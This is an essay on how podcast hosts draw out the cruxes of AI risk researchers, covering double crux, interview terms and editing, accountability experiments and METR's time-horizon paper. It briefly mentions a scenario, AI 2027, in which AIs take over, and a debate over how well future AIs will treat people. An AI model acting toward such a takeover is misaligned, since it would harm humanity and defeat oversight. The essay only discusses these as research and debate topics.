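# How interviewers draw out the cruxes of AI risk researchers

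## Cruxes, performances and three interview shows

AI risk researchers study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause great harm, including human extinction, and what might prevent it. They disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is, how soon it could come and which precautions would help. Their papers often show what they conclude more clearly than why they disagree, since an author chooses which objections to answer. In a long podcast interview, the host chooses the objections and can spend two hours on one person's view, pressing on the step that looks weakest. Interviews have therefore become one of the main public records of why these researchers disagree. The Dwarkesh Podcast, The 80,000 Hours Podcast and AXRP have published many of them.

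Some of these interviews bring out the claim that a guest's whole view depends on. In others, the guest talks fluently for hours, but a listener still could not say why an equally informed person disagrees. Telling the two apart requires defining what the host is looking for.

### Cruxes and double cruxes

The term "crux", in this sense, comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning. A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. Duncan Sabien's *Double crux* (2017) gave the first full public account of the method CFAR built on this idea.

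Sabien's example is school uniforms. One person wants middle school pupils to wear them because uniforms would stop rich and poor pupils from judging one another by their clothes. The other thinks this claim is "optimistic bullshit". If each would change their mind about uniforms after changing their mind about the claim, it is a double crux. Sabien counts finding it as progress even before anyone settles the claim, because the two now agree about what the answer depends on.

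The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose Ana thinks a catastrophe is unlikely because she expects small, recoverable failures to come first and frighten people into fixing the problem. Ben thinks a catastrophe is likely because he expects a capable system to hide its faults until nobody can stop it. Ana would worry as much as Ben does if she became convinced that no warning signs would come, and Ben would relax if he became convinced that they would. Whether warning signs come first is therefore their double crux. It is also easier to gather evidence on that question than on "how worried should we be?"

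In the procedure CFAR taught, the two people first define their terms and pick specific test cases. Each then looks for their own cruxes alone, and they compare lists. When they find an overlap, they imagine the claim resolved each way and check whether they would change their minds, since a claim that sounds central may not affect their views. Sabien admits that the search for cruxes is the weakest part of the method. The tips for it resemble things good interviewers do: asking for a prediction when "why?" gets no useful answer, replacing a general claim with a particular case, and attaching numbers to vague words.

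But an interviewer works under worse conditions than a workshop pair. Sabien distinguishes a strong version, where both people have agreed to use the method, from a weak version, where one person tries to improve the conversation alone. Hosts are nearly always in the weak version. They may hold no firm view themselves, and the guest's real opponent is usually somewhere else, so they can hope to find only the guest's own crux. Sabien warns that asking for someone's underlying reasons can sound like a trap to a person who feels under attack, and recommends the attitude "What do you see that I don't?" People who argue in public also have a motive to hide what their beliefs rest on, since opponents who cannot see this will attack the wrong point.

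### Why a claim can be more or less of a crux

All this assumes that there is a crux to find. Gregory Lewis argued in *Contra double crux* (2017) that on difficult topics there usually is not, because most considered beliefs rest on many considerations of moderate weight. An atheist who came to think that the argument from evil fails would probably remain an atheist for other reasons. If cruxes are rare, a claim that is a crux for both sides is rarer still. The two sides can also have different cruxes, or agree that a consideration is sound and disagree only about how much weight to give it.

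In the discussion that followed his post, Lewis derived a check for cruxes. In the strict sense, claim C is a crux for belief B if a person who gave up C would have to give up B. Not-C then implies not-B, so B implies C, and therefore P(C) ≥ P(B). This means that nobody can consistently be more confident in a belief than in its crux. If Ana is 90% confident that there will be no catastrophe but only 60% confident that warning signs will come first, and she names the warning signs as her crux, her numbers break this rule. She may have misjudged one of them. More probably, she has other reasons for her optimism, and the warning signs are a strong consideration that she has mistaken for a crux. Lewis guessed that at least a quarter of the cruxes that careful people name would fail this check.

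A CFAR staff member answered him with figures from its workshops, where participants had paired off and tried the method on a disagreement for about twenty minutes. Of 124 people, 49% said they had found a double crux. They rated the value of the conversation at 8.08 out of 10 on average, against 7.56 for the rest. Participants picked their own topics, had instructors at hand and judged their own success, so the figures don't rule out Lewis's suspicion that many of them had found strong considerations and called them cruxes.

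A teacher of the method gave a better reply, pointing out that a long list of reasons may depend on a single assumption. Someone can have many reasons to believe that objects fall at about 9.8 metres per second squared, such as textbooks, school experiments and a general trust in physics, but none of them matter if the person is standing on the Moon. People seldom state such an assumption because it does not occur to them that anyone could doubt it. *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics* defends the same position, that most disagreements have an implicit double crux, though it can be tricky to identify.

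We can use the idea of a crux without settling how common strict cruxes are, because a claim can be more or less of a crux. A natural measure is how far the conclusion would move, P(B | C) − P(B | not C). Ana is still 90% confident of "no catastrophe" and 60% confident of warning signs. She might be 98% confident of no catastrophe if the signs come and 78% if they do not (0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.78 = 0.90), so giving up the claim would lower her confidence by 12 points. Carla is also 90% confident of no catastrophe, but she is 90% sure of the warning signs and would be at 95% with them and 45% without them (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90). Giving up the claim would halve her confidence. Ana and Carla would tell a host the same overall confidence, and perhaps give the same reason in the same words. The host could tell them apart only by asking what they would think if that reason failed.

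### Three tests, and what fails them

An interview has surfaced a crux when a claim the guest made passes three tests. It passes the dependence test if the guest's conclusion would change substantially if the claim were false, the opponent test if an identifiable person or group denies it, and the evidence test if it is specific enough for evidence to bear on it. Sabien allows that some cruxes are still too abstract to investigate, and advises treating them as a new starting point and looking for the crux beneath.

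A debate between two AI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, shows that a claim can do well on one test and poorly on another. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that they disagreed mainly over the chance of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI progress feeds on itself, yielding AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. The claim specifies a date, and the two disagree about it. But the question in the title was what to do, and Patel also reports that they agreed about much of that, including that society needs a serious plan at either probability. If Erdil moved from 20% to 50%, his advice might hardly change, so the probability does poorly on the dependence test. Patel named another crux, about how well future AIs will treat people and how much it matters that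 present ones mostly seem nice. Much more could depend on that, but as he phrased it, it fails the evidence test because it doesn't specify which behaviour in present systems would count for either side.

The tests are easier to apply where the guest's argument is a chain. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* episode, also from 2026, Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that once AIs can do all of AI research and development, they may produce AIs that beat people at every job within about a year. Patel broke this into three claims:

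- success in AI research is easy to verify, so that companies can train AIs to be very good at it;
- automating the research would squeeze four or five years of progress into one;
- the AI at the end of that year could do essentially any job.

Greenblatt did not dispute the division, and the conclusion depends on every claim, so each is a candidate crux in nearly the strict sense. Lewis's objection has much less force here than against a belief with a dozen independent supports. Greenblatt also had an opponent in Patel, who had long expected shortages of computing power and of data from human experts to slow such a process.

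Their exchange then moved towards questions that could be checked. Patel doubted that AIs could come up with new ways of thinking about a problem, as opposed to results that a computer can verify. Greenblatt answered that machine learning is a shallow field compared with mathematics, and that what AIs lack is researchers' taste about experiments. He then asked how good a model one could train today with only the computing power used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The answer would show how much of the progress since then came from better methods, and so whether better methods alone could produce the progress he expects. Patel wrote afterwards that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that such a speedup was plausible.

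A performance is an answer that a guest shapes for the audience, or to suit their own position, and that does not show what their view rests on. Suppose the head of an AI company says that the risks are real, the benefits are enormous and the company will proceed responsibly. This answer fails all three tests, because the company's plans would not change if any of these statements became a little more or less true, no opponent denies them, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against them. A performance can also be much more specific. A vivid forecast with a date has opponents, and evidence will eventually confirm or refute it, but it may still be a performance if nothing the guest believes or recommends depends on it. Objections can work the same way. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on cruxes, created by Pablo, distinguishes a person's "true rejection" of a view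 from the objection they raise, which they could often see fully answered without changing their mind.

A guest who fails the tests may not be performing. Some people look for their own cruxes and find that their position feels too basic to rest on any. Others have not yet thought the question through. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The mission*, Patel complains that his guests often cannot answer complicated questions well on the spot, but concedes that some of the questions he cares about most would take anyone hours or days of work. He also describes something closer to performance. As AI companies grow more closed, he writes, the best people are less free to explain their thinking, and he rarely finds an industry expert who has nothing to pitch.

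### The three shows

Patel started the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2020, while he was studying computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. He first called it The Lunar Society, after an eighteenth-century Birmingham club whose members, including James Watt and Joseph Priestley, discussed the Industrial Revolution as it happened. His guests include heads of AI companies, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, leading researchers such as Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy, and many historians and economists. He says he wants the important debates of the period "to have happened on this podcast, and to have happened well". In 2026 he has also had researchers debate one another. In one such episode, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says he chose people at "openish companies" because he wanted details of what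 is happening at the frontier, which makes sense given his complaint about closed ones.

The 80,000 Hours Podcast began in 2017 as a project of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that has worked since 2011 to help people do more good with their careers. Rob Wiblin, the host, attributes the show to laziness. He was already interviewing people who worked on serious global problems and found it laborious to turn the conversations into articles, so he decided to publish the recordings. Most guests have direct knowledge of such a problem, and AI risk is one of several the show covers. Wiblin wants them to explain their thinking fully enough that a listener can see the problem as they do, and he treats the interview as a collaboration. Many episodes end by discussing what a listener could do about the problem, though Wiblin expects few people to use this part.

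Daniel Filan launched AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, in December 2020, with Adam Gleave, Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch as the first three guests. It is the narrowest of the three shows. In *About*, Filan describes it as conversations with researchers about their papers. He hopes these will give a sense of why someone wrote the paper and how it might reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's future potential. The conversation starts from claims the guest has already put in writing, which helps with the evidence test. The opponent test can be harder to pass on AXRP than on Patel's show, because there may be nobody in particular who rejects a technical paper.

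### What evidence there is about technique

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing interviewing techniques on any of these shows, for instance by asking similar guests the same question in two different ways, so the existing evidence is indirect.

The hosts have described their own practice, and they know things about it that outsiders don't, but they also have reasons to think well of it. Wiblin says that one can learn more from a collaborative interview than from an adversarial one, at least with the right guest. He has long experience as a host and some as a guest, but he has not systematically compared the two approaches. Remarks that count against the speaker deserve more trust. For example, Keiran Harris, who produces Wiblin's show, says that Wiblin tends to roll two questions into one, after which the guest has to talk for a long time.

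Transcripts let anyone check what a host asked and whether the guest answered, and they are the best evidence available on whether an exchange passed the three tests. They cannot show what the guest would have said to a different question, and they are not always complete or in their original order. 80,000 Hours usually moves the most important or engaging parts of a conversation towards the beginning and lets guests remove passages.

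Experiments provide comparisons that the other two kinds of evidence lack. Researchers have studied how people dodge questions and what changes minds, and some studies of expert disagreement have measured cruxes. But the participants were not in a two-hour conversation about their life's work with a host who had read it, so a technique that works on a voter or a panel of forecasters may work differently on an AI researcher whose employer is listening.

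## How invitations, length and the right to cut shape what guests say

A guest decides how candid to be partly based on terms that listeners never hear: who may see the questions, how long the session will run, and who decides what gets cut. Wiblin and Harris described their own terms around 2021 to Kearney Capuano and Aaron Bergman, who were starting a podcast for Georgetown University's effective altruism group (effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). 80,000 Hours published the conversation.

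### The terms at 80,000 Hours

Guests may read all the questions beforehand and strike out any they dislike. After the recording, the team sends them a transcript, and they can cut whatever they want or re-record a section. Harris tells them the show never uses anything they would not want it to.

In exchange, the team is choosy about whom it invites. Wiblin mostly avoids elected politicians, because he thinks he couldn't get past their training in caginess. He also avoids people who run part of a large organisation and have many stakeholders to keep happy. He says the right to cut wouldn't help them, since anything interesting they said might get them fired and would have to be cut, so he notes their names and waits until they resign or retire. Harris advises new podcasters to spend twenty minutes of a two-hour booking on a test call, and to be ruthless about rejecting people who are bright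 but communicate badly.

Interviewers book long sessions so that guests run out of prepared material. Many experts have a routine of about sixty minutes that they repeat on every show, so Harris books them for three hours or more, and by the third hour they have to say something new. Wiblin also finds that the best material comes in the third or fourth hour, after he and the guest have answered each other several times. He likes to let authors finish touring other podcasts first, so that he can react to what they said there. Long interviews also make better use of his preparation, since reading a guest's book takes the same time whether the interview lasts twenty minutes or four hours.

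Published episodes are usually shorter. In June 2026, the podcast directory Play Podcasts gave a median length of 2 hours 20 minutes for the show's 338 episodes. Some of those are short pieces, but editing also accounts for part of the gap. Harris says some guests have recorded for 10, 12 or 14 hours to make a two-hour episode, so most of what they said was never released.

### Why an unthreatened guest might say more

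Wiblin argues that adversarial interviews, which journalists tend to regard as the serious kind, teach nobody anything when guests have media training, because they can evade questions for as long as the journalist keeps asking. Less practised guests who cannot take a remark back must explain their view while imagining how someone might use each sentence against them. Wiblin has noticed himself doing this as a guest on other shows. Harris adds that a misjudged sentence could be a disaster, while a bold one that works makes the interview perhaps 15% better, so guests are too cautious.

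Suppose a frank remark brings the guest a benefit of v if it is well received and a harm of 50v if it backfires. The expected benefit exceeds the expected harm only if (1 − p)v > 50pv, where p is the chance that it backfires, so p has to be below 1/51, or about 2%. Nobody can tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk mid-sentence, so a sensible guest will drop anything that feels risky at all. A guest with the right to cut can make the remark, reread it calmly, show it to a colleague and keep it if the risk looks like 1%.

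Reviewing a transcript improves the guest's estimate of p but doesn't change the 2% threshold, so someone who already knows that a remark has a 10% chance of getting them fired will leave it unsaid or cut it later. Review rights therefore help people speak more freely if they are cautious because they are unsure, but do little for people who know exactly what they must not say. This fits Wiblin's refusal to invite the second kind of guest.

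Wiblin is tempted to favor collaborative interviews even with someone as powerful as Joe Biden. He suggests that one might do better because Biden would otherwise decline or give evasive answers, and the host would at least hear whatever Biden was willing to discuss. Perhaps so, but such a guest is willing to give a performance, and a host who accepts these terms may get a clear statement of the guest's priorities and still have no idea what would change them. Wiblin also grants that there are good reasons to ask powerful people hard questions.

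### What the right to cut hides

Listeners don't seem to notice the cuts. Harris says nobody has ever complained that an episode obviously came from several sessions. He wants to present the best version of each guest's views. Wiblin warns that guests sound more impressive than they are, because the team removes their mistakes and picks the topic they know best.

Harris cuts questions that "just don't go anywhere", including those where the guest admits to having no good answer or talks without giving one. These cuts help a listener who wants to understand a view, but they are less helpful to someone looking for the point where the view might fail. Suppose a host asked Ana, who is optimistic about AI because she expects warning signs before any catastrophe, what she would think if no signs came, and she had no good answer. That would be one of the most useful moments in the interview, because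 it would show that she had never worked out how much her optimism depends on those signs, but the edited episode would leave it out.

Rearranging sections also has a drawback. Harris likes being able to move the best part of a conversation to the front, which is hard if the host and guest keep referring back to earlier remarks. Wiblin can tell that Harris is unhappy when they do. This gives the host a reason not to point out that an answer in the third hour contradicts one from the first, although comparing the two is one of the main things a long session makes possible.

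Wiblin finds that guests who prepare answers want to keep their notes open, and that they begin to sound like a dull lecture as soon as they look at text, so he talks them into answering without it. But some questions are too complicated to answer on the spot, as Patel complained, and the obvious remedy is to send guests those questions a week ahead.

A more serious problem is that some people are never invited. Wiblin, who trained as an economist, told the students that he wished he had found more guests to argue that markets are the wrong tool in some area. He finds most such arguments unpersuasive, so he seldom comes across a guest he expects to persuade him. He had recently found one, Mushtaq Khan, whose views are more interventionist than his own. He had also never hosted a debate, partly, he said, because of "a degree of cowardice" about disagreeing with someone in front of a large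 audience. A host who picks guests by how sensible their views seem to him will tend to leave out people who deny what his guests assume. Listeners then hear about those opponents only from the guests, which makes it hard to tell whether any claim passes the opponent test.

Guests also select themselves. When Harris looked for someone to discuss s-risks, the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, the researchers he approached asked to wait, perhaps a year, until their research agenda was more advanced. The request was reasonable, but it means that guests tend to arrive after they have settled on a position, and research on accountability suggests that this affects how they think.

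### The audience, and when the guest made up their mind

Psychologists use "accountability" for the expectation that you will have to justify your views to someone. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on when it reduces people's biases, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. Summing up his research in an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said the useful kind requires an audience that people respect but whose views they do not know, and no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. In an earlier paper, Tetlock says that people become more self-critical if they learn, before they see the evidence, that they will have to justify themselves.

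The experiment closest to a podcast guest's situation is in Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger's *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), which asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some participants believed their answers were anonymous. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. They heard either that this person was consistently liberal, that the person was consistently conservative, or nothing about the person's views. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before marking their position on a scale, and the other half marked their position first.

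Coders then scored the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A text that saw only one side scored 1, and one that recognised two competing considerations without relating them scored 3. The averages were:

| Whom the participant expected to face | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (anonymous) | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
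| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who had not yet taken a position thought in the most complex way when they did not know what their listener believed. They seem to have tried to anticipate objections from every direction. Once people had taken a position, expecting to justify it made their thinking less complex, and they mostly wrote down reasons why they were right. This effect also required an audience, since anonymous participants scored about the same on complexity whether or not they had taken a position.

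An AI risk researcher who has published a forecast and then goes on a podcast has both. They probably also know the audience, because anyone who follows The 80,000 Hours Podcast knows roughly what its listeners worry about. Going by the experiment, such a guest will give more reasons for the published view and pass over the reasons against it. Two hours of this could sound thorough, but the listener still wouldn't know which reasons the guest could give up without changing their mind. The dependence test is meant to find that out.

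This seems to strengthen Harris's argument for long sessions more than he suggests. Past the guest's usual routine, the host can ask about things on which the guest has never taken a public position and has less to defend. But the experiment also suggests a risk. Participants who thought before marking their position, and knew their listener's politics, shifted towards the listener's views. On a 7-point scale where higher meant more liberal, they averaged 5.49 if they expected a liberal and 4.37 if they expected a conservative, against 4.80 for anonymous participants. Those who marked their position first showed no significant shift. So a guest may be stubborn on questions they have written about and too agreeable on new ones. A host can reduce the second problem by asking the new question before revealing what he thinks. This is harder for Wiblin, who says that regular listeners pick up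 his general worldview and that he does not hide it.

The same numbers partly support Wiblin. Among people who had already taken a position, those answerable to nobody wrote more complex thoughts (1.64) than those who expected to face anyone (1.32 to 1.47). If the right to cut makes guests feel less answerable, it should make them less defensive. The comparison is loose because those participants were anonymous, while a podcast guest eventually publishes under their own name. Research interviews that keep experts anonymous come closer to that condition.

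Comfort alone does not seem to determine how complex people's thoughts are. Participants who expected to justify themselves were more nervous than the anonymous ones (4.30 against 3.11 on a 7-point scale) but also reported having more fun. They included both the group with the most complex thoughts and the groups with the least complex. Wiblin treats a guest's anxiety as a drawback, but a guest who is a little nervous about answering a question in public for the first time, before an audience they cannot predict, may be thinking harder than a relaxed one.

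A single experiment shouldn't carry too much weight. The gaps in complexity are all less than one point on a 7-point scale, and participants defended positions they had taken only minutes earlier. A researcher has usually worked through objections for months before publishing and can repeat that work in an interview, but also has much more to lose by backing down. The tone of the questioning may matter too. A chapter on analysts, published by the National Academies, which advise the US government, lists tone among the things that could change how people respond to accountability, along with whether the audience cares more about how they reasoned or about whether they were right. The chapter also distinguishes changes in what people say they think from changes in how they actually think, and a transcript shows only the former.

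### Other terms, and what has changed since 2021

Patel's interview with Gwern Branwen shows a different way of making a guest feel safe. Branwen is a pseudonymous writer who concluded earlier than most that AI progress comes largely from scale, meaning bigger models trained on more data with more computing power. He recounts in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* that his one condition was that Patel could publish a transcript but no audio or video of him. People had attacked him and his family in the past, and he was worried about where computer security was heading. In return, Patel could ask about anything, including what it was like for Branwen to grow up with a hearing impairment.

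Patel and Branwen talked in person for several hours in August 2024. Afterwards they prepared a transcript together, rearranging some questions, removing padding and adding links. Patel still wanted a video, since hardly anyone who watches his podcast would read a transcript. Attempts with voice actors, computer-generated images and synthetic voices failed, so he re-enacted the conversation with a friend, Chris Painter, and replaced Painter on screen with an avatar. Patel told viewers at the start that the words were Branwen's but the voice and face were not.

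Branwen's condition restricted only the medium, whereas guests at 80,000 Hours keep the usual medium and may remove topics. His conversation with Patel reached a crux. Patel asked what people writing about AI in 2020 had got wrong, and Branwen answered that they had made a mistake he once made himself, thinking that progress depended on deep insights into algorithms. GPT-3 was his test because it was far larger than its predecessor and should have been unimpressive if scaling did not work. He changed his mind when he saw the results, while others read the GPT-3 paper as proof that scaling worked badly. His answer passes the dependence, opponent and evidence tests.

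The terms explain little of this, because Branwen had already written an essay on scaling. The interview added the history of his view. He was sceptical of the argument for years, and then results that fitted it slowly accumulated. He told Patel that the nice-sounding stories research papers give about where ideas come from are rarely true. An interviewer can ask for the true story, which often shows what evidence persuaded the person.

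Because the interview was re-enacted, viewers could not hear Branwen hesitate or speed up. Some complained that the "AI voice" was robotic, although it was Painter's. The text on Branwen's own site is in one respect better evidence than an ordinary recording, because some of his later thoughts, such as an example he says he would give now, are in square brackets, so readers can tell them apart from what he said to Patel at the time. The edits that Harris describes are not marked.

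Patel accommodated one guest he already knew and liked, but that does not show that he has a policy, and it is unclear what he offers others. It is also unclear what Filan offers his guests, although AXRP's format gives them some protection because they know the questions will be about their own paper.

80,000 Hours has changed its show considerably since 2021. In *Changes to the 80k podcast*, Hutchinson (2025) reported about 127,000 subscribers and announced that she would take over the show's strategy and experiment more. In *Big reveal*, Zershaaneh Qureshi introduced herself as a new host and wrote that the show had fully embraced video. Cuts may now be a little easier to notice, because on video the speaker's head jumps unless something covers the join, whereas an editor can hide an audio cut completely. The 80,000 Hours website describes the show's guests as ranging from academics and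 activists to entrepreneurs and policymakers, a wider circle than Wiblin's 2021 remarks suggest. It is unclear whether guests still have the same right to preview questions and cut answers.

### Guests who work for AI companies

Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that build it, so Wiblin's reason for avoiding people with many stakeholders applies to them. They know company secrets, their colleagues will hear what they say, and a careless sentence about safety could become a news story. Patel's preference for debaters from "openish companies" suggests that a researcher's employer now affects whether they are worth inviting.

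Employment may also influence which true things a person mentions. The study *Do the Right Thing* put advertising agency employees through a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to stress the most accurate information, and could lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to. Job insecurity can make this worse. Tetlock and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

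In June 2026 The 80,000 Hours Podcast published an interview of nearly three hours with Rohin Shah, one of Filan's first guests, about running AGI safety at Google DeepMind. According to the title listed on Play Podcasts, it also covers where he disagrees with "doomers", people who think that AI will very probably cause a catastrophe. So a senior employee of an AI company can give a long interview on the subject where his employer has most at stake. He may have excellent reasons for disagreeing with doomers, as many people outside the companies do, but an AI company has no reason to discourage that view. His public disagreement is therefore little evidence of how free he was to express the opposite view. Listeners would learn more about that from something he said against the company's interest, or from his account of what finding would make him advise it to stop a project.

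Wiblin's solution is to wait until people leave the company. The drawback in AI is that what a researcher knows about the most advanced systems can be out of date within a year. Former employees may also own shares in the company, be bound by confidentiality agreements, or hold a grudge.

The right to cut has another drawback with guests like these, because someone else may make the cuts. When Wiblin imagined giving Biden this right, he assumed that Biden's media staff might use it. If a company's press office reads the transcript, it will apply the company's idea of acceptable risk rather than the guest's, and it can remove sincere remarks that the guest would have kept. Without review rights, the researcher would probably be more guarded during the recording, but listeners would hear any "I can't talk about that" and know which subject the company wanted to protect.

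## Preparing for the interview

The terms of a recording affect how freely a guest speaks, but a frank answer is of little use if the host can't tell what is new or doubtful in it. To prepare, Patel often has to work out for himself what there is to read, Wiblin and Harris begin with what the guest has already told other people, and Filan works through a paper.

### Patel's week

In *How I prep for interviews*, Patel (2026) describes about a week of work for each guest. He wrote the piece himself, but Mercury, a financial technology company that sponsors his podcast, published it on its site with an introduction praising his rigour. The several weaknesses he admits to are the most credible parts of his account.

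Preparing to interview a historian or a scientist takes Patel a long time but is straightforward. He reads the guest's CV, books and papers and writes down questions as he goes. AI guests are often harder to prepare for because no textbook covers their work. To know what to read for Ilya Sutskever, Patel would have needed to know what Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, was working on, which would have made the interview less interesting. Before discussing data centres in orbit with Elon Musk, he made spreadsheet models and read papers about radiators.

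An interviewer can read for a week and still not understand something basic about the subject. Patel had been preparing for days to interview Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), before he noticed that he didn't understand how reinforcement learning worked with deep learning. Deep learning adjusts a neural network by backpropagation, which calculates how much each of the network's weights affects its error. In reinforcement learning, the reward comes from a separate environment, such as a game, so it isn't obvious how any one weight affects the reward.

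One standard solution differentiates only the network's own output, so the reward does not have to be traced through the environment. The network gives each possible action a probability, and backpropagation can calculate how each weight affects that probability. Training then makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The gradient of the expected reward is E[R ∇ log π(a)], where π(a) is the probability the network gave to the action it took and R is the reward. A host who had not worked this out might have spent part of the interview asking about something covered in textbooks.

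Patel uses three methods to retain what he learns. He makes flashcards and has a program quiz him on them over several years, because he has forgotten much of what he learned for earlier interviews. He also writes a "hot take" on the subject, which he either publishes or explains to a friend. He finds it most valuable to build what he is studying. If he needs to understand a class of algorithms for an interview with an AI researcher, he codes one from scratch. When that is impossible, he settles for a spreadsheet or a blog post.

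Flashcards seem to help him remember a fact while the guest is still talking, and a program that doesn't run seems to show him a gap in his understanding that he would miss by just reading. The hot take is closest to a search for cruxes, because defending a conclusion makes him decide which evidence it depends on, and he can then ask whether the guest's conclusion depends on the same evidence. But he doesn't trace any of his questions to these habits, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

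### Preparing more than the show can use

Harris says the team at 80,000 Hours sometimes has five to ten pages of questions left over after an interview. The team tries to ask about things the guest has never discussed in public. If a guest has already given a good lecture on the subject, the team may put it at the start of the episode so the conversation can begin where the lecture ends.

Wiblin usually waits until authors have toured other podcasts, which also helps him prepare because he can hear how they answer objections that the book doesn't address. If an author has told several hosts that critics misread a chapter, Wiblin can start from that reply and ask what would remain of the argument if the critics had read it correctly. Questions that go unused are probably not wasted either, because a host can't know in advance how a guest will answer and needs a follow-up ready for each likely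 answer.

Wiblin prefers episodes that will still be interesting in several years, so he can usually wait for guests to explain their views elsewhere before he interviews them. But AI changes quickly, and a forecast may be out of date by the time its author has done so.

### Two questions traced to a paper

Filan's preparation shows in his transcripts. In AXRP's *47* (2026), recorded in September 2025, he interviewed David Rein of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, about a paper Rein had co-written. Filan now works at METR, according to its *Daniel Filan* page, though he speaks as an outsider in the recording. He was sympathetic and knew the field, so the episode probably shows preparation working well.

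Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, gave AI models about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and compared the results with how long skilled people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes successfully half the time. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The trend matters for AI risk because AIs that can do weeks of research unaided might speed up AI progress.

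About 38 minutes in, Filan asked about "messiness", the way real work is often vague, changes while you do it and gives no clear feedback. Kwa and colleagues had checked the longer tasks for 16 such features. The average task had 3.2 of them and none had more than 8, whereas they estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Models did worse on messy tasks than the length of the tasks predicted, by roughly 8% for each extra feature. If that penalty kept growing linearly, it would remove between half and nearly all of the successes on a research paper, but this extrapolation goes too far beyond the data to be reliable. Kwa and colleagues also found that models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones.

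Filan had noticed that people rarely mentioned this part of the paper. He asked Rein whether length or messiness would better predict success on its own, and what the ideal measure would be if both mattered. The paper does not settle which predicts better. Length explains about 83% of the variation in average success rates. On one set of tasks, messiness explains about 25% of the variation that length leaves unexplained. But messier tasks also tend to be longer, so messiness alone might predict success better than the 25% figure suggests.

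Rein replied that METR was looking for other properties that predict success, and that the trouble with messiness was that people disagree about it. One of his colleagues would call none of the tasks messy, because a program scores them all and the instructions specify what the AI should do. This disagreement is close to a crux, because if the colleague is right, we can't infer anything about messy work from the similar rates of improvement, and someone who expects AIs to automate research soon because of the trend loses much of their evidence.

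Filan's next question came from an appendix in which Kwa and colleagues had calculated how much different models tend to succeed on the same tasks. The average correlation was 0.73, or 0.40 after adjusting for task length. Filan had seen from the diagrams that models from GPT-4 onwards resembled one another much more than earlier models did. He wondered whether companies had started using the same training data, or had all started training their models for software engineering.

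Rein said he didn't know. He suspected that the pattern might come from METR's set-up, since GPT-2, the oldest model, cannot use the software that lets newer models act step by step. The paper gives this some support, because Kwa and colleagues gave GPT-2 a score of zero on all the longer tasks without running it. GPT-3 also scored zero on them, so the oldest models could differ only on tasks that take people less than a minute. Filan's alternative would matter more if it were true, because a trend driven by training for software would be weaker evidence of what AIs can do elsewhere. Rein had already agreed that this was a legitimate concern.

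Filan also prepares this way for work other than technical papers. In episode 50 of AXRP (2026), he interviewed Eli Lifland about AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. The topics include why the scenario has two endings and why it takes the AIs so long to take over.

### What preparation lets a host do

A host who has read the paper can recognise a stock answer that might satisfy one who hasn't. When Filan asked whose time counts as the human time for a task, Rein explained that METR used people with relevant expertise and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that keeps a few very slow people from dominating. Kwa and colleagues say much the same in the paper's appendix.

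Filan objected that measuring tasks by how long they take people could group together tasks of very different difficulty. For people who know how, multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes and solving a simple differential equation might take about as long, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein warned that he was getting speculative, then said METR wanted to leave expertise out. Models could already solve mathematics olympiad problems that few people can, but they often failed at tasks slightly harder than booking a flight. He hoped that time measured something closer to agency, perhaps the number of actions a task requires.

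The paper uses completion time as a measure of difficulty in general. Rein's answer was narrower and easier to dispute, since someone could count the actions and check. He later said that METR had tried this and found it hard to learn much from the results.

Preparation also lets a host follow up on an answer immediately. Rein argued against measuring a task's difficulty by the share of people who succeed at it, because the result would depend heavily on which people METR chose. Filan immediately replied that the time horizon seemed to depend just as much on that choice.

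Rein disagreed because he thinks a success is more informative than a failure. People fail because METR has given them a task that needs an unfamiliar tool, because equipment breaks, or because they are paid bonuses for succeeding and give up on hard tasks to try easier ones. METR therefore counts only the times of people who finish. Filan could have pressed further, since Kwa and colleagues concede that counting only successes makes long tasks look shorter than they are, because people often fail more than half of them, and that this probably understates what the models can do.

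Third, preparation helps an interviewer notice when an answer conflicts with published work. Rein brought up the philosopher Toby Ord's argument in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a model might have a constant chance of making a fatal mistake for each minute a task would take a human. Filan recalled that Lawrence Chan, another of the METR paper's authors, had replied that METR's curve fitted better.

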